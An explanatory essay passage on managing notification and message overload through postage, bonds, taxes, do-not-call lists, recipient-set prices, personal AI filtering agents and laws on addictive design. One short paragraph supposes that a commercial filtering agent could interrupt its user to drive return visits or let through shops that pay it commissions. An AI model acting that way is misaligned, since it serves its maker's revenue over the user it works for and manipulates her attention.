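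The maker of a phone's operating system could cover more channels. Alerts from every app pass through the system, so the maker could count them without asking app developers to share data. A former partner at the startup investor Betaworks told Digiday that "the bulk of the burden" of fixing news alerts should lie with operating system makers. However, Apple and Google also make apps, so they might be stricter with other companies' alerts than with their own.

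### Postage, bonds and taxes

Bill Gates once suggested charging senders a penny or less per email, as Anderson and de Palma recount. A penny per message would add $250 to the cost of each sale for a spammer who finds one buyer in every 25,000 recipients, but only $1 per meeting for a sales agent that books a meeting with every hundredth email. Postage at that level would stop most spam but hardly affect the sales agents.

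In the message game, the right charge for a message is the harm it does to the other senders at the joint optimum. With value measured in dollars, the charge is $3 with two senders and $4.80 with five. The five then send six messages instead of ten, and the total value rises from $20 to $36. But they pay $28.80 in charges, which leaves them $7.20, less than the $20 they had without the charge. They would be better off only if they got more than $12.80 back in a form that didn't depend on how much they sent. Whoever sets the charge also has to know how many senders there are and how quickly their messages lose value.

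A flat charge is the same for useful and useless messages. In the earlier example, a charge of $3.50 would drive out the theatres, which earned $3 from each message read, but not the supplement sellers, who earned $5.

A refundable bond works better here. Anderson and de Palma describe a 2004 proposal by Van Alstyne and colleagues in which a sender puts down money and gets it back only if the recipient likes the message. Suppose the bond is $4, and the recipient rejects nine in ten messages from supplement sellers and one in ten from theatres. The bond then costs a supplement seller an average of $3.60 per message and a theatre 40 cents, so the theatres have more to gain from writing. Bonds could also protect trust, because a deceptive subject line would usually cost the sender its money. But they work only if the recipient is honest, because if she keeps the forfeited bonds, she can make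 money by claiming to dislike everything.

Belgroun and colleagues would tax platforms. They build on a formula by Carnovale and Ramirez, in which a platform pays nothing for a user who stays below a set amount of time and an increasing amount for time above it. Belgroun and colleagues add a similar charge for notifications:

T = Σ [t(xᵢ) + tₙ(nᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the time that user i spends on the platform, nᵢ is the number of notifications she gets from it, and t and tₙ are zero up to their thresholds. A platform might then stop sending notifications to people who are close to the time limit.

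The formula applies to each platform separately, so it misses a user's combined time across platforms. If the threshold were an hour a day, five apps that each took 50 minutes would owe no tax, although together they took more than four hours. Belgroun and colleagues also discuss restricting regulation to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, partly to spare smaller companies. Thirty small apps that each sent two alerts a day would then be exempt. A tax based on the argument about shared use would depend on the person's total across platforms, and no single platform has that figure.

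The harm is hard to measure, so the right tax is hard to set. In theory, the tax should equal the gap between the cost to society and the cost to the platform, at the level of use that is best for society. But nobody has a reliable price for an hour of attention or for damage to mental health, and the calculation should also subtract benefits such as access to information. Measured by time alone, an hour-long lecture and an hour of short clips count the same. Carnovale and Ramirez avoid part of the problem by linking the tax to what the platform earns from extra time. This removes the platform's reason to seek more time from heavy users, even if nobody knows the exact harm.

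Free-speech rights are another difficulty. Belgroun and colleagues cite the legal scholar John Newman, who rejects a general "attention right" because it would conflict with advertisers' right to speak, and prefers taxes. But in the United States, a tax on time spent with one kind of media would probably face a similar challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers because it singled out the press.

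### Lists, bans and a price for access

Anderson and de Palma compare several ways to control access to one recipient. They also account for the annoyance each message causes her when it arrives, such as when a phone rings, whether or not she reads it.

A ban stops all messages, while a do-not-call list lets each person choose between all messages and none. The list is better than a ban whenever some people would choose to stay reachable, because those people and the senders both gain. But too many people join the list, because they don't count the profit that senders lose. In the earlier example with 100 potential senders and a sending cost of $2, a recipient would join if each message annoyed her by more than 16 cents. If senders' profits are counted too, she should stay reachable until the annoyance reaches about $1.51 per message. The list is better than open access only if the annoyance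 it prevents is worth more than the profits and useful offers lost.

Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff proposed letting each person set a price for contacting her and keep the money, a scheme much like Fahlman's interrupt rights. A monopoly gatekeeper, such as a phone company, could instead sell access to her. Both would charge enough to end congestion, since a sender will pay more for a message that the recipient is certain to read. The recipient tends to charge too much, because she ignores the senders' profits beyond what they pay her. The gatekeeper also wants a high price, but it ignores her annoyance.

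The table applies these rules to the same example. It shows the total gain to everybody, in dollars, compared with no messages at all.

| Annoyance per message | Open access | Do-not-call list | She sets the price | Monopoly gatekeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¢ | 90 | 90 | 241 | 241 |
| $1 | 32 | 0 | 209 | 209 |
| $4 | −159 | 0 | 84 | 101 |
| $7 | −350 | 0 | 13 | −8 |

Anderson and de Palma find that, in general, her own price does better when annoyance is low enough for her to want more messages than the gatekeeper would sell. The two do equally well in the first two rows because both stop at 36 messages, the most she is willing to read. The gatekeeper does better when annoyance is moderate, because she would keep out too many profitable messages. Her own price does better again when annoyance is high, because the gatekeeper lets in messages that harm her more than they benefit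 anyone.

The totals don't show who gains and who loses. When each message causes the office manager $4 worth of annoyance, the gatekeeper earns $171 and the senders gain $59, but she loses $129. If she sets the price, she gains $59 and the senders gain $25. The gatekeeper arrangement is better overall, by $101 to $84, only if we count every dollar equally and assume that she keeps her phone. If her interest matters most, letting her set the price is clearly better.

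All of these rules also depend on senders obeying them. Anderson and de Palma wrote in 2008 that the US do-not-call list had caused a dramatic decline in telemarketing. But a scammer with a fake number can ignore the list. If only honest companies stop calling, a larger share of the remaining calls is fraudulent, and people have even less reason to answer.

### A personal agent as the filter

The office manager probably doesn't want to set prices for hundreds of senders. An AI agent working for her could decide what gets through, or find what she wants so that she doesn't have to open five apps. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies when a user gains from having an agent compare offers from competing platforms instead of staying with one.

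In their model, an item has a true value r between 0 and 1, but the platform can exaggerate it. The platform reports

A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it fills with exaggeration. If λ is 0.5, an item worth 0.6 gets a reported value of 0.8. When the agent believes every report, there is an equilibrium in which all platforms claim a perfect 1. The agent then has no way to tell them apart and chooses at random.

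A more careful agent records how far each platform's past claims exceeded what the user got, and subtracts that amount from the platform's next claim. This doesn't require the platforms to become honest. But the agent learns only from items the user has tried, so the number of tries needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's usual platform always provides a value of 0.5, one new platform provides 1, and thirty others provide nothing, while all 32 claim a perfect score. Over the first 16 tries, she gets less than 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 if she had stayed with her usual platform, and she also loses the time spent on the failed tries.

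Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations with 128 users and platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. With 16 platforms, the average user was worse off after 64 rounds but ahead by 0.048 after 4,096 rounds, or about eleven a day for a year. About a third of users were still worse off than if they had stayed with their original platform. In a second simulation, based on Amazon data about musical instruments, the average user ended slightly behind, though the difference could be due to chance.

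In the Amazon test, whether the agent was worth using depended on how the researchers measured an item's value. They first measured it by how closely the item resembled things the user had liked before, but that measure had a weak or even negative relationship with real ratings. When they instead used a model trained on ratings, the average user was better off using the agent. Correcting for exaggeration helped with both measures.

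A commercial agent would have the same problem, and its maker would have interests of its own. Instagram's notification software already filters the many messages a user could receive, and Meta trains it on clicks and time spent. A personal agent trained on return visits could start interrupting the office manager with summaries of what it had blocked. An agent that earned commissions might let through messages from shops that paid it. The manager would be safer if she paid for the agent herself and could see some of what it rejected.

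### Rules for senders who never meet

Ostrom's design principles are eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share. The people who use these commons, like the fishers of Alanya, usually know each other and expect to keep meeting. The table shows how each principle could apply to the companies that write to the office manager.

| Principle | How it could apply to her inbox |
| --- | --- |
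| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Poor fit while anyone with the address can write; better if senders must prove who they are |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Good fit, since software can adjust a limit to each person |
| Users help to make the rules | Poor fit, since the senders don't know each other |
| Monitoring | Senders can't watch each other, but a mail provider or phone maker can watch them all |
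| Penalties that start small and increase | Good fit if a banned sender can't return under a new name |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible if senders can appeal against a block |
| Authorities let users make their own rules | Doubtful, since an agreement among rivals to send less could break competition law |
| Smaller groups within larger ones | Possible, with a limit for each app inside a limit for the phone |

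A gatekeeper could supply several of these features even if the senders never interact. Google already sets tighter limits for repeat offenders, according to Android Authority. The curl and robocaller cases suggest that the most important missing feature is a way to identify senders.

The fishers' role in making the rules is harder to replace. The fishers at Alanya designed the rota they followed, so they had reason to think it fair and to report anyone who broke it. Senders have no such loyalty to a limit set by a phone maker and will look for ways around it. The office manager, whose attention the limit is meant to protect, has no say in it either. A mail provider could let users vote on default limits, or ask a random sample of them which messages they were glad to receive.

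Competition law might be less of an obstacle to limits on advertising if recipients set them. Rival advertisers who agree to send less may also keep prices high, as Meta does when it holds back ads on both Facebook and Instagram. Limits set by recipients carry less of that risk because recipients have no reason to protect advertisers' profits.

### Laws on addictive design

Lawmakers have mostly approached the problem through the design of individual services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from their design. The European Parliament complained in 2023 that EU law did too little about addictive features, and in 2025 the European Commission consulted on a proposed Digital Fairness Act that would deal with them more directly. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily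 found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, breached the Digital Services Act.

US states have written some of the most specific rules, mainly for children. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. Both laws also restrict notifications to minors at night, and California's covers school hours too. Neither would reduce the notifications the office manager gets, because she is an adult. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the technology industry's challenge continued. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules the same month.

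None of these laws covers the combined total of what a person receives from different companies. The Digital Services Act examines each platform's risks separately, so ten platforms could each send a defensible five alerts a day, and the user would get fifty. Turning off autoplay or notifications by default, which Belgroun and colleagues suggest, would help more because they would stay off until the user turned them on. But a user who accepted notifications one app at a time could still end up with too many.

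Shared quiet hours come closest to a limit on the total. A ban on notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. applies to every service the law covers, so together they can send none during those hours. China went further in 2021, when it told online game companies to serve under-18s only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A child who switches games gets no extra time if the companies check ages properly.

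Quiet hours work without companies sharing data or anyone putting a price on attention. But they block useful messages along with useless ones, and senders can move their messages to the hour after the quiet period ends. A daily limit across all services would prevent that, but somebody would have to count every company's messages to each person, and would then hold a detailed record of that person's life.
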